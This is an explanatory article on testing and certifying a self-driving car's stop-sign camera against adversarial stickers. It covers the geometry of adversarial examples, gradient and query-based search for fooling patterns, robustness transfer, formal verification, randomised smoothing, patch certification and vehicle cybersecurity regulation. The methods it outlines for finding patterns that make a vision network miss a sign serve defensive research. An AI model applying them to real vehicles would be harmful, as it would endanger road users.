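Suppose one random sticker pattern in a million makes the stop-sign camera miss the sign. A tester who tries 10,000 random patterns has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. An attacker with a copy of the network can try patterns on a computer and print only one that works. If each trial succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n independent trials is:

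P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Over ten million trials, the attacker's chance of success is 99.995%. At 1,000 images per second, those trials take less than three hours. If failures were ten times rarer, the attacker would need a little over a day for the same chance of success. But without a copy of the network, the attacker would have to drive past a real sign for each trial. At ten minutes per drive, ten million trials would take about 190 years.

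Few attackers would search at random. If the copy also gives a confidence score for "stop sign", the attacker can start from any pattern of 400 squares, change one square at a time and keep each change that lowers the score. One pass over the sticker takes 400 trials however rare failures are, though it may not find one. An attacker who also has the network's weights can estimate the effect of changing each square in a single calculation.

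*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) compared random testing with guided search on an artificial problem. A network had to decide which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point was on. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500-dimensional space. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random points.

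They then applied the gradient-based attack PGD to correctly classified points, keeping each point on its sphere so that the correct answer stayed the same. The attack found errors within 1,000 steps. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was only 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how this can happen. After training on a million points, its estimated error rate was at most one in 100 billion, although most of its 500 coefficients were wrong. The effects of the wrong coefficients cancelled out at a typical point, but an attacker could choose a point where they added up. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network on 50 million points, it learned a perfect boundary with no adversarial examples, so the errors were avoidable in this case.

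### How rare errors can be close to almost every input

On the sticker of 20 by 20 black or white squares, a random pattern has 200 black squares on average, and about 95% of patterns have between 180 and 220. Suppose the camera fails whenever at least 248 squares are black, which is true of about one pattern in a million. An attacker can turn a typical pattern into a failure by blackening 48 more squares, or 12% of the sticker. Two random patterns differ in about 200 squares, so a typical pattern is much closer to a failure than to another typical pattern.

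The effect grows with the number of squares. With 200 by 200 squares, a failure region that again contains one pattern in a million begins 475 squares above the average, which is only 1.2% of the sticker. Random variations mostly cancel out, so nearly all patterns are close to the average. Mathematicians call the general phenomenon concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that in many high-dimensional spaces, most of the probability lies close to any set that is large enough.

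Gilmer and colleagues proved a corresponding limit for their spheres, whatever the design of the network. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly:

distance ≈ z ÷ √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and z is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate. For 500 dimensions:

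| Error rate | z | Greatest possible average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 0.21 |
| One in a trillion | 7.03 | 0.31 |

Making errors 10,000 times rarer, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the average distance from a point to the nearest error. The proof relies on the fact that this distance is greatest when the errors form a cap around one pole. Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator, and even a small cap extends nearly to the equator. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the maximum for that rate.

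*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that if a class takes up enough of the sphere, nearly every point in it is close to the boundary with another class.

### Do real images behave like spheres?

The theorem assumes the data are spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that real data may be closer to a structured manifold, a thin surface inside the larger space of possible images.

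Gilmer and colleagues checked this with the MNIST digits. They constructed an artificial set of errors that included 1% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 6.59. For a real network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. Geometrically, errors could therefore be about five times as far away as the network's were. Better training could move errors further away without making them rarer, and they cite work that had already done so.

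Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) give a more general reply in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They call a classifier robust if, for nearly all inputs, no change smaller than some distance produces an error. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the inputs of at least one class are concentrated in a tiny part of the space. A robust input must be well inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its edge. In a 500-dimensional ball of radius 1, for example, the outer layer of thickness 0.1 contains all but about 10⁻²³ of the volume.

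Pal and colleagues also prove a partial converse. A robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in a small region and the regions hardly overlap, even after expanding by twice the size of the allowed change. Images of traffic signs may well meet this condition, since people can recognise a stop sign despite small changes to the image. But the proof gives no general method for finding the classifier. Pal and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, which apply to more evenly spread data.

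A low error rate therefore doesn't show how close the errors are, so a tester has to search for them. Covering a network's internal states doesn't replace that search, because adversarial examples occur throughout those states, as Li, Ma and colleagues found in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019).

None of these results gives a success rate for stickers. The theorems concern small changes to a whole input, while a sticker makes a large change to part of it and has to work from many distances and angles.

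### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

Even if an attacker can find failures, testers might eventually find and fix them all. This depends on how many there are, and security researchers have debated for years whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Suppose an attacker knows one weakness and the defender fixes five weaknesses chosen at random. The probability that the attacker's weakness is among those fixed is 50% if the system has ten weaknesses, but 0.05% if it has 10,000.

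Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that it makes sense to invest in finding and removing vulnerabilities if few remain. If there are always more, the money is better spent on distributing fixes quickly and on systems that can withstand a successful attack.

Spring argues that the supply of vulnerabilities is practically unlimited. No general procedure can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and Spring shows that a general procedure for identifying all vulnerable states would solve that problem. Real computers have finite memory, but a program using 3.5 gigabytes has more than 10 to the power of eight billion possible states, far too many to check one by one. This is a good argument that we can't have a complete list of vulnerabilities for arbitrary software, but it is weaker for any particular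 program, because the lack of a general method doesn't show that the program has many vulnerabilities.

The evidence from real software is mixed. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), which argues that vulnerabilities are infinite, describes two earlier studies. Ozment and Schechter followed the OpenBSD operating system for 7.5 years and found that reports of vulnerabilities in its original code became significantly less frequent, but the median vulnerability had survived for at least 2.6 years. Rescorla found a roughly constant rate of discovery in two web servers, as one would expect if fixes hardly reduced the number of vulnerabilities left to find.

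New code can also replace the vulnerabilities that testers remove. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this as a pool U from which testers discover a share λ per month, while developers add η new vulnerabilities. Leaving out vulnerabilities that disappear for other reasons, such as the removal of old code:

change in U per month = η − λU

The number of remaining vulnerabilities settles at η ÷ λ, the number added each month divided by the fraction found each month. If developers add ten a month and testers find 5% of the remaining ones, it settles at 200. Tools that find 20% a month would reduce it to 50. It eventually reaches zero only if developers stop adding vulnerabilities. Each retraining of the stop-sign camera's network could add new ones.

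### How often two people find the same vulnerability

Researchers also study rediscovery, in which two parties independently find the same vulnerability, because frequent rediscovery suggests that the supply of vulnerabilities is small. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that more than one party had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The paper also cites an earlier study of Microsoft products that found a rate of just under 8%.

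Researchers at the think tank RAND estimated that a second party finds about 5.7% of secretly held vulnerabilities each year, and that these vulnerabilities last an average of 6.9 years before public disclosure, according to a press release quoted by the security company Flashpoint. If the yearly rate stays constant, a second party would find about a third of them within 6.9 years.

Rediscovery may now be more common because many people use the same language models. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba now arrive in more than one report. This overlap could mean that few bugs remain, or only that the searches are not independent. Capture-recapture estimates have the same problem.

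Recent results haven't resolved the debate. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026, describes how Firefox's developers used Anthropic's language models to search the browser's code. Mozilla concludes that the defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, also argues that every fix leaves fewer bugs. But in June Stenberg had 18 vulnerabilities waiting to be announced, up from 13 a week earlier, and *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 22 for the October release. These numbers show that a long record of careful maintenance is weak evidence that few vulnerabilities remain, but they don't refute the argument, because improving tools can produce more reports even while the number of remaining bugs falls.

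Mozilla's optimism depends on Firefox being built from modules that people can understand, and a neural network isn't built that way. The earlier example had 10¹⁰⁸ harmful sticker patterns, far too many to remove one at a time. But retraining can remove many related patterns together, as the experiments with clusters of errors showed, so the number of underlying weaknesses could still be small. The rediscovery studies cover ordinary software, so they don't estimate that number.

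When vulnerabilities are dense, finding another can still be worthwhile if attackers are likely to find the same one. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) therefore ties the value of a report to the chance that an attacker would exploit the vulnerability before another well-meaning finder reported it. For the camera, this is a reason to fix weaknesses to published attacks first, because anyone can reuse those attacks.

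### Measuring the attacker's effort

A tester can also measure how much effort an attack takes. The useful figures are the number of queries to the system, the equipment, the access to the car or its software, and the working time needed to reach a stated success rate. Here is an invented set of results for the stop-sign camera:

| What the testers had | Preparation | Success on the target car |
|---|---|---|
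| A published pattern and a printer | 1 hour | 5% |
| Public networks for computing new patterns | 1 week | 15% |
| An identical car for rehearsals | 3 weeks | 70% |
| The network's weights and an identical car | 1 week | 90% |

These figures would help a carmaker decide what to protect. Keeping the weights secret would delay an attacker by two weeks and make the attack somewhat less reliable, while an attacker who couldn't rehearse on an identical car would do much worse. The table also connects the results to a threat model, which a single failure probability does not.

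But each row only shows that a certain amount of effort was enough. A more skilled team might need less, so the figures are upper limits on the effort an attacker needs. If a team tries its methods for a month without success, the carmaker has useful evidence about similar attackers, but only weak evidence about anyone with a better idea.

Such figures can go out of date quickly, as browser security shows. Mozilla writes that the industry had long considered it unrealistic to eliminate exploits (working attacks on a vulnerability). The industry instead aimed to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Part of that cost was the time of experts who could find bugs by reasoning through source code. Mozilla reports that computers could not do this a few months earlier, but that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do it as well as the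 best researchers.

Firefox 148 fixed 22 security bugs found with an earlier Anthropic model, and Firefox 150 fixed 271 found with Mythos Preview. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities in April, up from a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to more capable models and to better ways of directing them and filtering their output. An estimate made in late 2025 of the effort needed to attack Firefox would have been far too high by spring, even for code that nobody had changed.

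Defenders can also benefit when vulnerabilities become easier to find. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders if they can fix vulnerabilities and deliver the updates quickly. Bagnall adds that language models make it easier to work out an attack from a published fix, which puts users who update late at greater risk. A carmaker that needs months to retrain, test and distribute a new network would gain less than a browser developer.

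The Firefox figures concern source code, so applying them to attacks on cameras is an inference. The computing work, such as adapting a published method to a new car, could plausibly become cheaper in the same way, but a language model does not make it easier to climb a signpost unnoticed. Testers should therefore report computing, equipment and physical access separately, and date each figure. The same applies to the feasibility ratings in a threat analysis.

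### Does protection against known attacks carry over?

A carmaker may want to know whether a camera hardened against the attacks on its list also resists new ones. Researchers have tested this on ordinary photographs. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the correct answers for the altered images. The most common attack used in this training, known as L∞, can change every pixel by up to a small fixed amount.

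*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun et al., 2019) trained 48 networks, each against one of eight attacks, and tested them on the others. A score of 100 meant that a network matched the best accuracy achieved by training against the attack used in the test. Training against L∞ changes of up to 32 brightness levels per pixel, instead of 8, raised the score against L∞ from 82.6 to 88.1 but lowered the average score against six other attacks from 42.2 to 31.8.

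In a later revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues tested more modern networks against eight attacks that the developers had not used in training. These included computed snowflakes, wood-grain patterns, warping and coloured polygons. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly:

| Network | Unaltered images | L∞ attack | Eight other attacks, average |
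|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained against L∞ | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

Training ResNet-50 against the L∞ attack helped a little against the other attacks, and Kaufmann and colleagues found that the two kinds of robustness are correlated across networks. But a tester who used only the L∞ attack would have ranked the second network far above the third, although the third was almost twice as accurate under the other attacks.

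The average also combines very different results. The ResNet-50 trained against L∞ kept 23.9% accuracy under the wood-grain attack but only 0.7% under the coloured polygons. An attacker who could choose among the eight attacks would use the polygons.

Better training can improve robustness to unseen attacks to some extent. Kaufmann and colleagues combined L∞ training with PixMix, a method that mixes other images into the training images, and average accuracy under unseen attacks on the small CIFAR-10 images rose from 37.3% to 45.1%. To measure this robustness, a tester has to keep some attacks out of development and use them only at the end.

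Kang and colleagues found that light adversarial snow, with flakes computed to mislead the model, exposed more errors than heavy random snow. A stop-sign camera that passes thousands of random simulated snowstorms may therefore still fail when an attacker chooses where the white spots go. Kang and colleagues altered photographs digitally, so their results don't show how well protection against stickers would carry over to projected light on a real road.

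### When probability does limit an attacker

Some attackers can't search. They may have no copy of the system, only one chance at a particular car, and little control over the weather, the light or the car's speed. The tester can then treat the viewing conditions as random while still assuming that the attacker chooses the best available pattern:

success probability = the highest value, among the patterns the attacker can prepare, of the share of viewing conditions in which that pattern works

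Suppose an attacker has three patterns, which work in 2%, 5% and 40% of conditions. After rehearsing on an identical car, the attacker would choose the third and have a 40% chance of success. Without rehearsing, and with no other reason to prefer one pattern, the attacker's chance is the average of the three, about 16%.

In road tests by Wang and colleagues, two of the 12 combinations of an attack and a stop-sign camera worked. As a rough example, an attacker who picked one of these attacks and one of the two cars at random would have had about a 17% chance of success. Rehearsing each attack once on the vulnerable car would have raised the chance to nearly 100% for that car.

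A low failure probability may not limit an attacker, because a single attack can affect many cars. If a sticker left on a sign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling each approaching car, independently, the chance that it fools at least one of 5,000 cars is 99.3%. A low probability per approach therefore protects a passenger who passes the sign once much better than it protects everyone who drives past it.

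Testers can adapt the earlier sampling plan to such attackers by freezing the strongest pattern they have found, instead of the procedure for generating patterns, and drawing only the driving conditions at random. The resulting limit applies only to that pattern, so an attacker who finds a better one could exceed it.

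## Can verification cover a whole set of attacks?

Testers try inputs one at a time, so they can miss one that an attacker later finds. Verification instead proves a property of a whole set of inputs. A network has certified robustness on a set if there is a proof that its output is the same for every input in the set. For example, the set could contain every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most one brightness level in each colour value. A 32-by-32-pixel photograph has 3,072 such values, so the set contains 3³⁰⁷² images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶. The proof covers all of them, so it holds whatever method an attacker uses to search the set, including methods not yet invented.

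This amounts to 100% coverage of a list that nobody could write out. But each proof starts from one photograph, so researchers report how many photographs have one:

certified accuracy = (test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a proof) ÷ (all test images)

### Bounding what a network can do

Suppose the brightness x of a stop-sign photograph can vary from −1 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). In a tiny network, neuron a outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and neuron b outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The score for "stop sign" exceeds the next-highest score by 1.5 − a − b, and the network answers correctly as long as this margin is positive.

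The simplest method calculates a range for each neuron and passes it on to the next layer. Neurons a and b each range from 0 to 1 but are never positive together, so the margin never falls below 0.5. The method ignores this dependence and calculates a lower bound of −0.5, so the proof fails.

A verification tool can fix this by splitting the set at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, b is 0, and for x between −1 and 0, a is 0. The margin is at least 0.5 in both cases. The tool can also use sloping lines instead of fixed limits, because a is never above (1 + x) ÷ 2 and b is never above (1 − x) ÷ 2. These two limits always add up to 1, which proves the margin of 0.5 without splitting.

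Each neuron that might be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 50 such neurons give about 10¹⁵. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine splitting with sloping bounds calculated on graphics processors. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which determine whether a harmful input exists, from conservative ones, which may fail to prove a true claim. When a conservative method fails, the tester still doesn't know whether an attack exists.

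One conservative method uses a limit on how fast the scores can change. If a two-class network's score is 0.5 and can change by at most K per unit of distance, no change shorter than 0.5 ÷ K can reverse the answer. (Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.) Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a safe value of K, but it is usually much larger than necessary. For example, ten layers with a limit of 2 each give 1,024. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this by building networks in which no layer can increase a distance. Their largest network has two billion parameters.

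### Results from the verification competition

Each task in the competition consists of a network, a set of inputs, a claim about the output and a time limit. The table gives the results of the best tool for each group of tasks:

| Network | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
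| Classifier for 200 kinds of object (TinyImageNet) | 200 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Indoor classifiers, with slight camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |

The best tool proved every claim about VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters. But some of those claims cover changes to only a single pixel, so the network's size alone doesn't show how much the tool proved.

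No tool proved any claim about the traffic-sign networks, although they have fewer than two million parameters and two of the three read more than 95% of German test signs correctly. The tasks use nine images and allow each pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels. Only 27 of the tasks allow changes of 5 or more, so at least nine of the 36 counterexamples change no pixel value by more than 3 levels. Most of the networks' weights can only be +1 or −1, which is unusual, so the result may not apply to other sign classifiers.

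Verification tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. On a group of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have been right, but false proofs could easily have gone unnoticed because the designers had filtered out images with known adversarial examples. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

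### Proving a radius with random noise

Randomised smoothing works without analysing the network's internals. To classify an image, the system makes many copies and adds random noise to every pixel value in each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It then runs the network on all the copies and returns the most frequent answer. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, so the car would also have to run the network many times per image.

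Cohen and colleagues proved that the most frequent answer cannot change within this distance of the original image:

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is the probability of the most frequent class under noise, p₂ is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

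The proof works because an attacker who changes the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and after a small shift the new cloud still overlaps heavily with the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network would be most affected by such a shift. Even for that network, a shift of 0.5 lowers the probability of "stop sign" only from 99% to about 91%. At a shift of 1.16 the probability falls to 50%, and beyond that the answer could change.

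Testers have to estimate these probabilities from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If all 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "stop sign", the zero-failure limit puts p₁ above 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.37. Using 100,000 copies raises the radius only to about 2.0. Random sampling does limit the attacker here, because the defender draws the noise after the attacker has chosen the image.

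A radius of 1.16 is far smaller than the change a sticker makes to an image. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, which moves the image a distance of 1.73. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values and can move an image by up to the square root of 7,500, or about 87. A patch that changes each value by only 0.3 still moves the image by 26.

Certified accuracy is modest even for small distances:

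| Source | Images | Allowed change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | ImageNet | distance of 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Hu and colleagues, limited layers | ImageNet | distance of 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, limited layers | ImageNet | distance of 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The older smoothing result is higher at a distance of 1, but unlike the certificates of Hu and colleagues, it depends on sampling. Smoothing has also improved. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% on ImageNet at a distance of 1.5. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, certified accuracy drops quickly as the set of attacks grows. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports 65.1% when each pixel value can change by 2 of 255 levels, and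 35.8% when it can change by 8.

### Covering every position of a sticker

Patch certificates suit stickers better because they limit where the attacker can change the image instead of how much. PatchCleanser produces such certificates by masking parts of the image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to German traffic signs. In one set-up, the attacker can place one 5-by-5-pixel patch, with any content, anywhere on a 32-by-32-pixel image.

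The masks are 9 pixels wide and start every 5 pixels. A patch that starts at pixel 7 occupies pixels 7 to 11, and the mask that starts at pixel 5 hides pixels 5 to 13. The same works for a patch in any other position, because each mask is four pixels wider than the patch. Six mask positions across and six down make 36 masks, and at least one of them always hides the patch completely, whatever is printed on it.

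To certify an image, the tester applies each of the 36 masks alone and each of the 630 possible pairs to the clean photograph. If the network classifies all 666 masked versions as "stop sign", the image is certified.

Suppose an attacker then adds a patch. The defence runs the network once with each mask. If all 36 answers are the same, they must be right, because at least one mask hid the patch. If they differ, the defence checks whether each minority answer stays the same under every possible second mask. A wrong answer fails this check, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores "stop sign". If the majority is wrong, the mask that hides the patch gives the correct minority answer, which passes because the tester has already checked that mask with every second mask. The defence returns a minority answer that passes, or the majority answer if none does.

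Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8% of test images with an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. Masks over the centre of a sign hid the digits, so speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 looked the same. After they trained the network on masked images, certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, while the defended network's accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The retrained system was right 85.7% of the time against patches computed to fool the undefended network, so its accuracy against the worst possible patches must lie between 60.0% and 85.7%.

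Each of these patches covers 2.4% of the image, equivalent to a sticker about 12 cm wide on a 75 cm wide stop sign that fills the picture. Larger stickers need larger masks, which hide more of the sign. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) found that its method's certified accuracy dropped almost linearly as patches grew.

Certified detection gives the weaker guarantee that a patch will either leave the answer unchanged or trigger a warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that its method could certify nearly all correctly classified images, including traffic signs. A car would still need a safe response to the warning, and an attacker might use patches to trigger warnings.

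### Angles, distances and light

Brightening a 32 by 32 image evenly by 0.05 is barely visible, but it changes all 3,072 values and moves the image by about 2.8, well outside a radius of 1.16. Certificates for changes in lighting or geometry therefore describe the change with one or a few numbers, such as a brightness or an angle, and cover only the images those numbers can produce.

In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certified systems that detect the car ahead as it turns by up to 30 degrees either way or as its distance varies between 10 and 15 metres. They divided the 60-degree range into 600 steps and calculated, for each step, how far the camera image and the LiDAR points could move from the nearest checked angle. They then used smoothing to prove a minimum detection confidence for any change within that limit. The table shows the share of 62 simulated scenarios that were certified.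 A detection counts if its confidence is above 0.8, and a position counts if the predicted and true boxes overlap by more than half of their combined volume.

| Detector | Sensors | Turning: detected | Turning: position | Distance: detected | Distance: position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
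| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sensor fusion helped, but only with the right design. The proofs guaranteed that FocalsConv would detect a turning car, but not that it would locate the car correctly. In every scenario, the researchers found angles at which its predicted position was in fact wrong. The proofs also assume that, within each small step, the image changes most at the ends of the step. Huang and colleagues checked this by experiment but did not prove it.

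The allowed changes can be extremely small. In the competition's indoor tasks, the camera moves by at most a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. At that scale, covering one metre of a car's approach to one stop sign in one kind of light would take 50,000 proofs.

### Object detectors and LiDAR

The simplified YOLO detector in the competition uses a much smaller network than the original and takes 52 by 52 pixel images. The property to verify is that at least one predicted box still reports the same object with enough confidence. Proving this would rule out attacks that hide a stop sign within the allowed change, but not attacks that add a false one. *LipSSD* (2026) describes formal verification of detectors as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large models. A variant of smoothing can certify both the class and the position of a detected object, but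 only for changes that are small in Euclidean distance.

For LiDAR, some certificates cover attackers who add or delete a limited number of points. The methods behind them classify parts of the point cloud separately and take a vote. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) notes that these certificates don't cover small shifts in the points' positions, and proposes one that does. A carmaker would need both kinds, because a laser attack can create false points and a moved object shifts real ones.

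### From the formal set to the road

The sign certificates of Saxena and colleagues cover changes within one square patch. They don't cover two small stickers at opposite edges of the sign, a poster over the whole sign, or a projected image. They also don't cover attacks on the camera itself, such as those using a laser or sound, unless the resulting change to the image stays within such a patch.

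The proof also starts from an image of a single sign. In a car, a detector must first find the sign and crop it from the street scene. If a sticker makes the detector crop a slightly different area, nearly every pixel in the classifier's input changes, and the certificate no longer applies. To cover this case, the proof would have to include the detector.

An image from the road may also have been attacked already. A certificate for such an image can prove that small further changes will not change a wrong answer. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed network by the radius within which the wrong answer is certified. PatchCleanser's certificate avoids this problem during testing by starting from a clean image with a known label, but on the road the label is unknown and the image may not be clean. *MRCert* (2026) attempts to certify images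 that may already contain a patch.

A proof for one photograph also does not cover every image in the operational design domain. A photograph taken a metre closer to the same sign can easily lie outside the certified distance. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) states that "No useful classifier can be robust everywhere," so a tester cannot demand certificates around every possible image. The classifier's answer has to change somewhere between a stop sign and a speed limit sign.

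Testers can partly close this gap by sampling photographs at random and certifying each one. Saxena and colleagues certified 60.0% of 2,000 randomly chosen test images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 62% for signs photographed in the same way. This figure holds for the worst patch in the set, unlike failure rates estimated from sampled attacks, so the tester doesn't have to guess which patches an attacker would use.

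A car also sees each sign in more than one frame. If the car stores the signs it detects, a single certified frame would defeat any attempt to hide the sign with a patch from the set. If a detector had certificates for 60% of frames, and frames were independent, 99.99% of ten-frame approaches would include at least one certified frame. But some signs may have no certificate in any frame. In a smaller network that Saxena and colleagues trained without masks, none of the 651 images of speed limit signs had a certificate, so more frames of those signs would probably not have helped.

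## How much coverage do standards and regulators ask for?

In countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval for each new type of car. The two regulations most relevant to the stop-sign camera are Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity, and Regulation 185, which covers cars that drive themselves and should take effect in early 2027. Both require sufficient testing, but neither sets a minimum coverage percentage.

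### The UN's list of threats

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle regulations. Its *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which includes all amendments in force since January 2025, requires manufacturers to carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment and "appropriate and sufficient testing" of their security measures. The authority must refuse approval if either is missing, but the regulation doesn't define "exhaustive" or "sufficient", or set a rule for when testing may stop.

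An annex to UN R155 lists 67 numbered examples of attacks and vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must consider all of them, "as well as any other relevant risk", so it has to identify the remaining risks itself. Governments can revise the annex. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), all 35 parties present voted to improve its examples of spoofing.

Most of the entries concern servers, communications and software. One is "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors". Another includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for instance with a magnet on a gearbox sensor. No entry mentions cameras, road signs or neural networks.

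The annex also pairs threats with countermeasures, but the ones it lists for sensors don't suit a sticker on a sign. For interference with sensors, it prescribes security controls on systems with remote access. For manipulated sensor information, it prescribes measures against unauthorised access, but someone who puts a sticker on a sign doesn't access the car. When a listed countermeasure doesn't fit, the manufacturer has to find another. For falsified driving data, such as mileage, the annex suggests comparing data from different sources, which would be more useful here. The car could check the camera's output against a map, for example.

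The regulation uses the word "coverage" only once, in the phrase "Cybersecurity testing with adequate coverage", and doesn't define "adequate". It lists this testing as a countermeasure against software bugs and leftover development tools such as debugging ports.

The authority must also test a vehicle, either alone or with the manufacturer, to check whether the manufacturer has implemented the security measures it documented. The authority tests a sample, focusing on the risks that the assessment rates as high. In the example network that Yang and colleagues rated, 20 of 101 threat scenarios had a risk value of 4 or 5. If an authority picked five of those 20 at random, it would have a 25% chance of testing any particular one. It would be even less likely to test a threat that the manufacturer had wrongly rated low.

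Each authority decides how to judge the evidence. Before its first approval, it must share its methods and minimum performance levels with the other authorities, which can comment on them. An authority could therefore set its own coverage threshold.

After approval, the manufacturer must keep its risk assessment current and report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its countermeasures still work. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that a UN working party approved a fourth supplement in September 2026 to clarify the regulation's scope.

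### Testing against cybersecurity goals

Manufacturers can use the standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), to prepare for approval. On its page *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, describes the regulation's requirements as closely matching the standard's.

After the threat analysis, the manufacturer sets cybersecurity goals, such as "nobody can make the car miss a stop sign by altering the sign". According to iTeh Standards' summary of the standard, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, the manufacturer then needs evidence that the goals are adequate and that the vehicle achieves them. The goals come from the manufacturer's own analysis, so an attack the analysts overlooked may have no goal or test.

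Packt's *Validation testing*, part of an engineering handbook, explains that the standard places validation at the level of the whole vehicle. Engineers usually validate by penetration testing, looking for unknown vulnerabilities that would violate a goal. Testing the whole car suits the stop-sign camera, because it also shows whether the car remembers signs or uses a map. But the share of goals tested is a weak measure of coverage, because a team that tries one unsuccessful attack against each of its 12 goals has covered 100% of them.

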